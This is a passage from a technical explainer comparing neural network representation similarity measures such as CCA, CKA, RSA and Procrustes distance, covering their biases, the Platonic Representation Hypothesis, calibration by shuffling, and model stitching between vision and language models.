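CKA therefore falls to 0.71 for a change that has no effect on the outputs, but stays close to 1 for a change that makes the label unreadable. It stays close to 1 because the columns for *S* and *D* in the table are nearly proportional. Only the small differences between 101 and 99 still encode the label.

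The same deletion can also produce very different scores. If we delete the second unit from *H* instead of *S*, CKA between the original *H* and the reduced version is 16 / √(32 × 16), or about 0.71. Both deletions lose the same information, because *H* and *S* differ only by a stretch that the readout can undo.

### Why CKA depends on high-variance directions

Kornblith and colleagues also write CKA in terms of principal components:

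CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨*u*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ⟩² / √(Σ λᵢ² × Σ μⱼ²)

Here λᵢ is the sum of squared activations along the *i*th principal component of *X*, and *u*ᵢ is the pattern of those activations across the inputs, scaled to length 1. The same quantities for *Y* are μⱼ and *v*ⱼ. The term ⟨*u*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ⟩² is large when two components follow the same pattern, and CKA multiplies it by the variance of both. CCA based on squared correlations has the same form without the λs and μs, so every component counts equally.

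In *S*, λ is 400 for the first unit and 4 for the second, so the second unit has about 1% of the variance. Because CKA multiplies λ by μ, a unit's influence on the score depends roughly on λ², which is 160,000 for the first unit and 16 for the second. The second unit therefore has about 0.01% of the influence on the score.

Ding and colleagues compare the three approaches in this situation, where two representations have the same components but different amounts of spread. CCA gives a perfect score whatever the amounts. Before normalisation, Procrustes distance compares the square roots of the λs. These are 2 and 2 for *H* and 20 and 2 for *S*, so (20 − 2)² gives the 324 we found earlier. CKA uses products of the λs, so the largest ones affect the score most. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) derives how sensitive CKA and the angular form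 of Procrustes distance are to each component, and also concludes that CKA emphasises components with high variance.

CKA can also make similar representations look different. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding enough irrelevant noise to one of two identical representations lowers their CKA to at most about √(*k*/*P*), where *k* is the number of dimensions the original representation occupies and *P* is the number of inputs. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, that limit is about 0.1. CKA falls even though the original activations are still present, because the noise accounts for most of the variance.

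Linear CKA uses the dot product to score how alike two inputs are. Other versions of CKA use a different scoring function, or kernel. The most common alternative is the RBF kernel, exp(−distance² / 2σ²), which scores nearby inputs close to 1 and distant ones close to 0. A small σ emphasizes small distances. Kornblith and colleagues got similar results with both kernels in most of their experiments.

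### Distances and neighbours

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) also compares tables of relations between inputs. Klabunde and colleagues credit it to Kriegeskorte and colleagues, who developed it in neuroscience. We choose a way to measure how differently a network represents two inputs, apply it to every pair of inputs in each representation, and list the results. For *n* inputs, each list has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 entries, because the order within a pair does not matter. The score is the correlation between the two lists. RSA is therefore a family of measures, since the score depends on both how we measure difference and which correlation we use.

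Suppose we use ordinary straight-line distance. The six distances between the four inputs are then:

| Pairs | *H* | *S* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, 3 and 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 and 3, 2 and 4 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 and 4, 2 and 3 | 2.83 | 20.1 | 20 |

Spearman correlation, the usual choice for comparing the lists, uses only the rank order of the distances. It is 0.87 both for *H* and *S* and for *S* and *D*. Ordinary (Pearson) correlation uses the distances themselves, and is 0.50 for *H* and *S* but more than 0.9999 for *S* and *D*. The deletion changes 20.1 to 20, which hardly affects the Pearson correlation but creates a tie in the ranking. The tie lowers the Spearman correlation, but no more than the harmless stretch does.

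Nearest-neighbour overlap uses even less of the geometry. For each input *i*, we find the *k* inputs closest to it in each representation, usually by cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two rows of activations). If these sets are *N*(*i*) and *M*(*i*), the overlap is

(number of inputs in both sets) / (number of inputs in either set)

and the score is the average over all the inputs. If an input has ten neighbours in each representation and five are in both sets, its overlap is 5/15, or 0.33. Some researchers divide by *k* instead, which gives 0.5, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.

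In both *S* and *D*, the nearest neighbour of input 1 is input 2, which has the opposite label. With *k* = 1, the overlap between *S* and *D* is therefore 1, even though *D* has lost the label. In *H*, two inputs tie for nearest, so we compare *H* with *S* using *k* = 2, and the overlap is again 1. Neighbour overlap correctly ignores the harmless stretch but, like CCA, fails to detect the deletion.

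### Which changes should count?

The next table lists the changes that leave each score the same, and then the scores from the example. The invariances of the CCA variants and CKA come from Kornblith and colleagues and the survey by Klabunde and colleagues.

| Measure | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map | *H* and *S* | *S* and *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA (average) | ignored | ignored | ignored | 1 | 1 |
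| SVCCA | ignored | ignored | counts | 1 | 1 |
| PWCCA | counts | ignored | counts | 1 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance | ignored | counts, unless normalised | counts | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Linear CKA | ignored | ignored | counts | 0.71 | 0.99995 |
| RSA (straight-line distance, Spearman) | ignored | ignored | counts | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Neighbour overlap (cosine) | ignored | ignored | counts | 1 | 1 |

The Procrustes figures are normalised squared distances, so 0 means identical. For the other measures 1 is a perfect match.

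A linear map can change the SVCCA score because a stretch may change which components the 99% cut keeps. A rotation can change the PWCCA score because it mixes the units, and PWCCA's weights add up absolute values unit by unit. For RSA and neighbour overlap, which transformations change the score depends on how we compare two inputs. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that rotation and uniform scaling leave cosine similarity unchanged, while rotation and translation leave straight-line distance unchanged. Uniform scaling changes straight-line distances but not their ranking. RSA originally correlated two inputs' activations across units, and a rotation can change that correlation.

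The main dispute is whether a measure should ignore all invertible linear maps, since the next layer can undo any of them. Raghu and colleagues thought it should. They trained two small networks from different random starting weights to reproduce the same simple functions. The most active units in the two networks looked unrelated, but the leading pairs of directions from SVCCA were almost identical.

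Morcos and colleagues, who took the same side, compared networks trained on correct labels with networks that had memorised random ones. They found that the first group had representations more similar to one another when measured with PWCCA, but not when measured with straight-line distance or cosine similarity between the raw activations. This supports aligning representations in some way before comparing them. It doesn't show that the alignment has to allow every linear map, since the raw comparisons did not even allow for rotations.

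Kornblith and colleagues argued that a similarity measure should ignore only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. They gave several reasons:

- Their objection about layers with more units than inputs, which we met earlier, matters in practice. Some convolutional networks have layers with more units than their training sets have pictures, so even the whole training set would be too small for a useful comparison.
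- Training depends on scale. In the simple linear case, gradient descent, the standard training method, learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most. Stretching a direction therefore changes what a network learns and when. A fixed rotation does not, provided the distribution of starting weights is the same in every direction.
- Networks trained from different random weights tend to agree on which directions have high variance. When Kornblith and colleagues plotted the CIFAR-10 test pictures along the two largest principal components of a layer, they found similar arrangements in two separately trained networks. CCA would give the same score to two networks that matched only in their largest components and two that matched only in their smallest.

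A measure that ignores both rotations and the rescaling of individual units must also ignore every other invertible linear map, as CCA does, because a rotation, then a rescaling of individual units, then another rotation can produce any such map.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. CCA correctly treats *H* and *S* as equivalent if we want to know what a later layer could extract with unlimited precision, but the tenfold stretch is a real difference if we want to know whether training produced the same arrangement of inputs. The example is also artificial, since it puts the label in the direction with the least variance. How much the example matters in practice depends on whether trained networks keep important information in such directions, and Ding and colleagues found cases where BERT, a language model, does.

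Williams and colleagues treat the invariance as something for the researcher to choose. Before aligning two centred matrices by rotation, they transform each one to

*X*(α*I* + (1 − α)(*X*ᵀ*X*)^(−1/2))

where *I* is the matrix that changes nothing, and α is a number from 0 to 1. At α = 1 the data stay as they are, and at α = 0 this is full whitening. The distance is the angle that remains between the two matrices after the best rotation. For *H* and *S* it is 39° at α = 1, 24° at α = 0.1 and 0° at α = 0. The two representations can thus be far apart or identical, depending on a setting that the data do not determine.

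It is debatable whether a similarity measure should ignore even uniform scaling. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) argues that a measure that normalises out differences in overall scale needs more inputs for an accurate estimate. Its experiments on recordings from monkey brains favoured a relative of CKA without this normalisation, particularly when there were few recordings.

### Matching layers across retrained networks

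Kornblith and colleagues proposed a practical test for similarity measures. If we train the same design twice from different random weights, the fifth layer of one network should be more similar to the fifth layer of the other than to its third or eighth. They trained ten convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, each with ten layers, and left out the final layer. For every remaining layer in each network, they found the most similar layer in each of the other networks and counted how often it was the corresponding one.

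Linear CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time. Guessing among the nine layers would succeed about 11% of the time, and none of the CCA methods did much better. Plain CCA was correct only 1.4% of the time, so its mistakes must have been systematic. Linear regression from one layer's activations to the other's identified the correct layer 45.4% of the time. The numerator of CKA, without the division that removes overall scale, did so only 22.2% of the time, which is evidence that ignoring uniform scaling helps in this task.

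CKA's advantage was much less clear in other network designs. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to translate English into German and repeated the test on them. Balogh and Jelasity later ran it on twenty image classifiers, ten of them convolutional networks (ResNet-18) and ten small vision Transformers (ViT-Ti). The table gives the percentage of layers that each measure matched correctly.

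| Measure | Convolutional network | Translation Transformer | ResNet-18 | ViT-Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA (average) | 1.4 | 85.3 | – | – |
| SVCCA | 9.9 | 78.2 | – | – |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 88.5 | 12.5 | 8.3 |
| Procrustes distance | – | – | 19.2 | 18.3 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 78.6 | 96.1 | 34.8 |

The Transformer figures are for activations taken just after layer normalisation, which rescales each token's activations. Kornblith and colleagues also took activations at three other points in each of the 12 sublayers. Across the four points, linear CKA ranged from 73.6% to 95.6% and PWCCA from 87.0% to 96.1%. CCA's failure on the convolutional networks therefore does not extend to all networks. This is probably partly because the Transformer's sublayers all have the same width, while the convolutional layers differ in width. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen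 and Brbić, 2026) shows that width alone can raise many similarity scores, even for unrelated representations.

For the image classifiers, PWCCA correctly matched one in eight blocks in ResNet-18 and one in twelve in ViT-Ti, exactly the accuracy of choosing the same block every time. CKA did far better on ResNet-18 but matched only about a third of the blocks in ViT-Ti.

A low score is hard to interpret because the test assumes that layers at the same position have the same role in both networks. Convolutional networks often shrink the grid of activations at fixed points, which gives layers at different depths different roles. The blocks of a vision Transformer all have the same shape, so two training runs could divide the computation differently among the blocks. Block 5 in one network might then best match block 6 in the other, and the test would count that correct match as an error.

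## How network size, sample size and outliers distort geometric scores

A geometric score can rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with what two networks have learned. Moving a few points can pull CKA towards 0, while wide layers, small samples and similarities among the inputs can push it towards 1. These effects matter most when researchers compare networks of different sizes, for example to test whether more capable networks represent the world in more similar ways.

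### A few distant points

A single input can dominate CKA if its activations lie far enough from all the others, because it then creates a direction with very high variance. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how far this can lower the score. They considered a copy of a representation in which some of the points move further and further in one direction. CKA between the original and the copy approaches

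ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖*m*‖²/*v* × √*d*

Here ρ is the fraction of points that move, *m* is their average starting position relative to the centre, and *v* is the average squared distance of all the points from the centre. The participation ratio *d*, (Σλ)²/Σλ², estimates how many dimensions the points effectively occupy.

Suppose 10,000 points fill 100 dimensions evenly, and we move one that starts at a typical distance from the centre. The three factors are about 0.0001, 1 and 10, so CKA approaches 0.001 as the point moves farther out, although the other 9,999 points haven't moved. The point has to move a long way, since CKA is still about 0.5 when it is 40 times as far from the centre as a typical point, and about 0.1 at 100 times.

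Moving a large group of points lowers CKA much faster. Davari and colleagues placed 10,000 random points in each of two neighbouring 1,000-dimensional cubes, then slid one cube away. CKA between the original and moved sets soon fell below 0.2, even though the points within each cube kept their relative positions. CKA with an RBF kernel gave the same result unless σ was very small. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, they moved some images' activations in the layer before the output without crossing any boundary between classes. CKA fell almost to 0, yet one linear classifier could still label both the original and moved activations with more than 90% accuracy.

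They also retrained a network to produce whatever CKA scores they chose between its layers, while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. One retrained network had high CKA scores between all its layers, and its accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5%. In another, the grid of layer-by-layer scores resembled a Christmas tree. In the first network, training had moved the representations of a group of images from one class away from the rest, although the training objective did not specify how to reach the target scores.

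These manipulations are deliberate, and Davari and colleagues accept that they may never arise in many applications. But outliers do occur in ordinary networks. Their paper cites Nguyen and colleagues, who traced the high CKA between the later layers of very large networks to a few dominant inputs. An outlier raises the score if it is present in both layers and lowers it if it is present in only one.

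### Few inputs and many units

CKA compares tables of dot products between inputs, where the diagonal holds each input's dot product with itself. If a layer has *p* independent random units, diagonal entries are about *p*, while off-diagonal entries are only about √*p* in size. With enough units, the diagonal outweighs everything else, so any two such tables look alike.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the CKA of two unrelated random matrices with *n* inputs and *p* and *q* units. It can be rearranged as

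CKA ≈ 1 / √[(1 + (*n* + 1)/*p*) × (1 + (*n* + 1)/*q*)]

They compared a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units with others that had between 10 and 250,000 units. The formula gives a score of 0.07 when the second matrix has 10 units, 0.50 when it has 1,024, and 0.71 when it has 250,000. If both matrices had 250,000 units, unrelated data would score above 0.99. In real layers the units are correlated, so the participation ratio matters more than the number of units. This usually makes the inflation smaller than the formula suggests, but harder to predict.

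Debiased CKA, a correction that Kornblith and colleagues added to a later version of their paper, leaves out the diagonal and adjusts the centring to match. In the same test, its score stayed near 0 at every width.

The problem is serious in neuroscience, where each extra image takes more scanner time. Murphy and colleagues compared ResNet-18 with brain scans of people looking at 720 images. They then shuffled the scans, so that the network's activations for one image were paired with the brain's response to another. Ordinary CKA hardly fell, so most of the original score did not depend on matching the images. Debiased CKA was about 0 for the shuffled scans and slightly positive for the correctly matched ones. It also reproduced the earlier finding that early visual areas resemble early layers and later areas resemble later layers. For magnetic recordings of brain activity, debiased CKA showed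 no similarity.

Kornblith and colleagues reported earlier that CKA between separately trained networks approaches 1 as the networks get wider. Wider networks may well learn more similar representations, but width alone also raises the score.

### Similar inputs produce similar activations

Davari and colleagues found high CKA between the early layers of a trained network and those of an untrained one with random weights, although the two networks' filters looked completely different. Both networks receive the same images, and an early layer changes them only a little, so two images with similar pixels tend to get similar activations in either network.

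Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, made two random networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of a trained ResNet-18. On 20 CIFAR-10 images, the first layers of the two random networks had a CKA of 0.99. The original network and a copy trained further on CIFAR-10 scored only 0.95, although they should have had much more in common.

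To correct for this, Cui and colleagues built a third table of dot products from the raw pixels. From each network's table, they subtracted the multiple of the pixel table that best predicted it, then calculated CKA from what remained. The random pair now scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72. Because there were only 20 pictures, the small-sample effect may also have contributed to the original scores.

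In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared one ImageNet-trained network with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using pairs of random networks as the baseline. In the fourth of eight blocks, either none or 28% of the trained pairs scored above the random range on ordinary CKA, depending on how the random networks were made. All of them did on the corrected version. From the fifth block on, no more than 4% scored above the range on either version. The deeper layers may really differ, since the two datasets contain different classes, but the correction may also fail there because it assumes that activations depend linearly on pixel similarity.

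Subtracting the pixel table makes sense if we want to know what training has added, but it may not always be appropriate. Two networks that both keep similar-looking pictures close together do arrange the inputs alike.

### Do capable networks converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks with different designs, training tasks and types of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks trained on either recover the same structure behind them.

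Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models. The models that could solve more of a standard set of visual tasks were more similar to one another, while the weak models varied more. The team then compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. Row *i* of the vision model's activation matrix came from an image and row *i* of the language model's matrix came from its caption, so the team could compare the two matrices in the usual way. Better language models were more similar to vision models, and in a further test more detailed captions raised the similarity.

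They offer several reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few, larger networks are better able to find the best representation, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and one description, and neither loses any information. Suppose a network learns to tell which observations tend to occur close together in time. Under certain conditions, the dot product of its activations for observations *a* and *b* becomes

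log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))] + constant

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that the two occur together. These probabilities are the same for the pictures as for the descriptions, so both networks end up with the same table of dot products, apart from the constant.

Real captions omit a lot, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence such as "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to picture. They expect networks to converge only as far as their data overlap. *The Concept of Representation in ML*, a 2026 philosophical critique, is more sceptical. It argues that some of the reported similarity may come from chance correlations, and that evidence of shared statistics would not show that networks have recovered reality.

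The measured similarity between language and vision models is also modest. Huh and colleagues scored it as the fraction of *k* nearest neighbours that two models share, and the highest score was 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether that was strong or weak. Gröger and colleagues prove that two unrelated representations score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, where *n* is the number of samples. With ten neighbours and 1,024 image–caption pairs, that is about 0.01. A score of 0.16 is far above chance, but it means that more than eight in ten neighbours differ.

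### Calibrating scores by shuffling

The hypothesis concerns networks as they become more capable, and more capable networks are usually wider and deeper. Width inflates CKA as described above. Depth can also raise the reported score, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 40-layer networks have 1,600.

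Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a permutation test, which works for any similarity measure. They keep the rows of one activation matrix in place and shuffle the rows of the other, so that each image lines up with the wrong caption. Each matrix still contains exactly the same activations, but any similarity that remains is due to chance. They repeat this hundreds of times and take as a threshold τ the score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

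(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or 0 if the observed score is below τ. When the reported score is the highest over all pairs of layers, they apply each shuffle to every layer at once and record the highest score that it produces. The threshold then includes the advantage of searching through many layers.

For example, suppose two representations have independent units and would have a CKA of 0.25 with unlimited inputs. With as many units as inputs, the measured CKA is about 0.625 and shuffled data score about 0.5, so the calibrated score is (0.625 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.25. With eight times as many units as inputs, the measured CKA rises to 0.917 and the shuffled score to 0.889, but the calibrated score is still 0.25.

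Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison of language and vision models with 204 pairs. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with the language model's capability.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes (as a similarity) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

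Gröger and colleagues conclude that the trend in global measures, which use all the distances or dot products, largely disappears. Calibrated CKA showed no systematic increase with model size, although the correlation of 0.45 is not zero. The trend in shared neighbours persisted, and it appeared again when they compared language models with the larger video models. However, a version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no similarity after calibration, so the models had neighbours in common but not the distances between them. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

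Much of the original case survives this correction. Huh and colleagues based their main results on shared neighbours and reported only a very weak trend with CKA. They considered CKA too strict for their purpose because it also counts how precisely two networks agree about unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. Gröger and colleagues describe their result as refining the Platonic hypothesis, and caution that a lack of calibrated evidence for global convergence doesn't prove that networks aren't converging globally. Still, the evidence supports something weaker than a single shared representation, since two networks can agree on every input's neighbours and differ in the rest of their geometry.

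### What the networks might share

Shared-neighbour scores are local and depend only on which inputs are close, whereas CKA is global and depends on numerical values. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests which of these two differences matters, using a global measure that does not depend on exact distances. The measure compares minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. For *n* inputs the tree has *n* − 1 links, and the score is the fraction of links that two networks' trees share.

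On the same 204 pairs of models, tree overlap also rose with capability after calibration, and its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968. You et al. conclude that networks converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, though they acknowledge that the tree captures just one kind of global structure. However, a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and those links make up more than half of the tree. Some of the correlation therefore results from how the trees are constructed, and tree overlap is only weak evidence about the global arrangement.

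They also tested distances directly by giving each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two networks. Under the most tolerant setting, a twofold difference halved the weight, and the neighbour score kept 85.6% of its original value and the tree score 83.0%. Under a setting ten times stricter, the scores kept 39.2% and 34.9%. A stricter rule necessarily lowers the scores, but their association with capability also weakened at both scales, which is more informative. This supports the finding of Gröger and colleagues that agreement on neighbours does not extend to exact distances.

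Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest a reason for this pattern. They propose that each object has a few attributes out of a very large number, and that a network represents the object roughly as a weighted sum of directions, one per attribute. The attributes belong to the object, so they are the same for every network, while the directions and weights depend on the network and its training. Two objects that share many attributes will be close together in any good network, but the distances between less similar objects can vary from network to network.

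To test this, Bangachev and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to rewrite the activations of models for text, images or both as combinations of dictionary entries, which stood in for attributes. Nearest-neighbour overlap was usually higher for the rewritten activations than the originals, especially between a text model and an image model. In a separate test on English words, text models agreed more about common words than about rare ones. Disagreement was roughly proportional to 1/√(word frequency), as expected if it came from random error that shrinks with more training examples. The models in these experiments had at most 4 billion parameters, and sparse autoencoders often fail to separate attributes cleanly.

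Bangachev and colleagues also dispute that width raises similarity scores only by chance. They argue that real activations are far from random, and that a wider layer has room for attribute directions that interfere less with one another, which could make networks truly more alike. They found that the dictionary entries did overlap less in wider models. This is a fair objection to explanations that rely on random matrices, but it applies less to the permutation test, which shuffles the real activations. If width made the networks' global geometry more similar, scores should rise more for correctly matched data than for shuffled data, and the calibrated CKA scores show little sign of this difference.

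### What a sound comparison reports

A bare statement such as "CKA = 0.8" leaves out most of what a reader needs in order to judge it. Four additions would help:

- **A shuffled baseline.** It has to go through the same steps as the real score, including any search for the best pair of layers. If the inputs come in groups, such as frames from the same video, the shuffling has to preserve those groups.
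- **An untrained baseline.** Shuffling breaks the match between inputs, so it cannot reveal how much similarity comes from the inputs themselves. Two random networks that receive the same pictures can easily beat a shuffled baseline. Scores from untrained networks of the same designs, on the same inputs, show how much of the similarity exists before any learning.
- **The number of inputs and the width of each layer.** It also helps to check whether the score changes with a larger sample. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most versions of CKA settled by about 10,000 ImageNet pictures, but that one with a narrow RBF kernel needed 30,000.
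- **More than one measure.** Davari and colleagues recommend this, along with plots of the activations, which can reveal a distant group of points. Shared neighbours and Procrustes distance make a useful pair, because a network can match another on one and not on the other.

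## Stitching: running one network's activations through another

Even when two networks score well on every geometric measure, it may be unclear whether one could work with the other's activations. Stitching tests this directly by joining the first part of one network (the sender) to the readout of another (the receiver) through a small trained layer (the stitch). If the joined network does the receiver's task about as well as the receiver does alone, researchers consider the two representations compatible. Early results were good enough to suggest that all successful networks learn much the same thing, but researchers later got equally good results by feeding random noise into an image classifier.

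### Joining two frozen networks

For an input *x*, let *a*(*x*) be the sender's activations at the chosen layer, *b*(*x*) the receiver's own activations at its chosen layer, and *g* the receiver's readout. The receiver's normal output is *g*(*b*(*x*)). The stitched network instead computes

*g*(*T*(*a*(*x*)))

where *T* is the stitch. The weights of both networks stay frozen, and training adjusts only *T*.

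*T* is usually an affine map, which here need not be invertible. Between convolutional layers, researchers use a 1×1 convolution because a full affine map would have too many weights. For example, a layer with 64 filters and a 7 by 7 grid holds 3,136 activations per image, so a full affine map between two such layers would have almost 10 million weights. A 1×1 convolution applies one affine map, from 64 numbers to 64 numbers, at each of the 49 grid positions, and has only 4,160 weights. If the two grids differ in size, Balogh and Jelasity resize the sender's grid first. In a Transformer, researchers similarly apply one affine map to every token.

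Stitching goes back to Lenc and Vedaldi (2015), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. When they joined two networks directly, the result was wrong on more than 99% of pictures because the numbering of units is arbitrary, so a trained layer is needed to connect them. This layer, the stitch, also has to be weak, since a powerful one could learn the task itself and succeed with any sender. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, found that retraining the whole readout could hide the difference between a trained sender and a random one. To check that their own stitches were weak enough, they tried an untrained sender, and accuracy fell sharply, especially in the later layers.

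Bansal and colleagues score the result by the stitching penalty, the stitched network's error minus the receiver's. Others divide the stitched network's accuracy by the receiver's to get a relative accuracy. If the receiver is 92% accurate and the stitched network 89%, the penalty is 3 percentage points and the relative accuracy is about 97%.

Stitching handles the earlier four-input example better than CKA, which rated *S* as more similar to *D* than to *H*. Suppose the receiver is the network with representation *S*, whose readout uses the sign of the second unit. If the sender has representation *H*, a stitch that multiplies the first unit by 10 reproduces *S* exactly, and the penalty is 0. If the sender has representation *D*, which lacks the second unit, no stitch can get more than two of the four labels right, and the penalty is 50 points.

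Activations irrelevant to the receiver's task don't affect the penalty either. Irrelevant noise lowers CKA, but Bansal and colleagues point out that a stitch can give it zero weight.

The choice of *T* also determines which differences stitching penalises. Shuffling the positions in an activation grid leaves CKA unchanged. But a 1×1 convolution can't undo the shuffle, because it acts on each position separately, and the readout's filters depend on which positions are neighbours. Stitching with a 1×1 convolution therefore penalises the shuffle, which seems right for images.

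### Two ways to train the stitch

Task loss matching trains the stitch to make the whole stitched network good at the task:

minimise over *T*: average of loss(*g*(*T*(*a*(*x*))), *y*)

where *y* is the correct label for *x*. In a common variant, the receiver's own output *g*(*b*(*x*)) takes the place of *y*, and the stitched network learns to imitate the receiver, mistakes included.

Direct matching uses neither the labels nor the readout. It tries to reproduce the activations that the receiver's readout normally gets:

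minimise over *T*: average of ‖*T*(*a*(*x*)) − *b*(*x*)‖

In practice this is linear regression from one activation matrix, *X*, to the other, *Y*. The best linear map is *X*⁺*Y*, where *X*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *X* (a generalisation of the inverse that also works for non-square matrices). Balogh and Jelasity computed this map from only 100 images. If we allowed only rotations and reflections, the remaining gap would be the Procrustes distance.

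The two objectives can favour different stitches. Suppose *S* is the representation of both sender and receiver, but the stitch can pass on only one direction. Direct matching keeps the first unit, which has 99% of the variance, and loses the label. Task loss matching keeps the second unit and gets every label right. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik and colleagues limited the stitch between trained networks to 4, 8 or 16 directions and found that task loss matching was clearly more accurate. They concluded that the size of a principal component is a poor guide to how much useful information it carries.

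Lenc and Vedaldi had seen a similar split when they trained maps to undo the effect of flipping pictures upside down. From the third convolutional layer onwards, maps trained on the task led to far fewer classification errors than maps fitted to the activations, even though the fitted maps matched the activations more closely.

### Early successes

Lenc and Vedaldi used AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, as the receiver. They tried three senders with similar designs, one trained on ImageNet, one on Places (a collection of photographs of scenes), and one on both. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet pictures that each stitched network misclassified. AlexNet alone misclassified 43%.

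| Stitch after convolutional layer | Sender trained on ImageNet | On Places | On both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| 2 | 46 | 47 | 46 |
| 3 | 46 | 50 | 47 |
| 4 | 46 | 54 | 49 |
| 5 | 50 | 65 | 52 |

The first two layers were nearly interchangeable, whatever the sender had learned to recognise. By the fifth layer, the network trained only on scenes was a much worse substitute. This fits the common view that early layers detect general features such as edges, while later layers specialise.

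Bansal and colleagues extended the method to networks that differed in many more ways. For each of six designs, they trained two networks on CIFAR-10 from different random weights and stitched them at a series of layers. The error rose by at most about 3 percentage points. On ImageNet, they stitched networks that had learned their representations without labels into one that had learned with labels, and the error rose by at most about 5 points. They repeated this comparison on CIFAR-10 and also measured CKA, which varied between 0.35 and 0.9 from layer to layer, while the error never rose by more than 3 points.

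Bansal and colleagues described two extreme possibilities. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every network learns its own internal representations, incompatible with those of other networks. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after the novel's opening line about happy families being alike, all successful networks learn roughly the same representations. The researchers took their results as evidence for the second scenario.

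They also argued that stitching can reveal which of two representations is better, which a symmetric score such as CKA can't do. When they replaced the early layers of a network trained on 10,000 pictures with those of a network trained on 25,000, accuracy improved. Layers from a wide network also improved a narrow one, but not the reverse.

Csiszárik and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions. With task loss matching, two separately trained copies of ResNet-20 could be joined at nearly every layer with almost no drop in accuracy, and relative accuracy at the worst layer was 80%. Direct matching worked fairly well at many layers but failed badly at several others. Wider networks were easier to stitch.

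In another experiment, they stitched a trained network to itself. They began with a stitch that changed nothing, then trained it to lower the CKA between the original and the transformed activations without losing accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7 and accuracy hardly changed. The readout therefore tolerates a substantial change in geometry, though they had trained the stitch to find one.

### Stitching language models

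Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, joined smaller and larger models from the same family by fitting affine maps between their residual streams. A residual stream is the running list of numbers for each token, to which every layer adds its results. They trained the maps to match activations directly, because training on next-word prediction would have taken much more computation, and added a penalty that encouraged the maps in the two directions to undo each other. They used SVCCA scores to choose which layer of the larger model to pair with the smaller model's layer.

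The table gives the next-token loss, for which lower is better.

| Pair | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70m and 160m | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

When Chen and colleagues stitched GPT-2 small into GPT-2 medium, the loss was almost exactly that of GPT-2 small alone. The later layers of the medium model could use the small model's activations, but could not make up for what those activations lacked. The loss was 0.31 higher than that of GPT-2 medium alone, so the geometric mean probability of the correct next token was about 27% lower.

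Chen and colleagues conclude that the models share many features, and that the weaker model limits the stitched network's performance. The GPT-2 result fits this conclusion well, but stitching the smaller Gemma model into the larger one produced a network that did much worse than either model alone. Its typical probability for the correct token was about 60% lower than the larger model's. Some of that loss must come from the stitch, or from a real mismatch between the representations.

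The maps were still useful. Chen and colleagues trained a linear probe on the smaller Pythia model and applied it to activations mapped down from the larger one. The probe was about as accurate as one trained on the larger model. They also transferred directions that make a Gemma model answer in a chosen language, which worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others.

### Accurate stitches between layers that do different work

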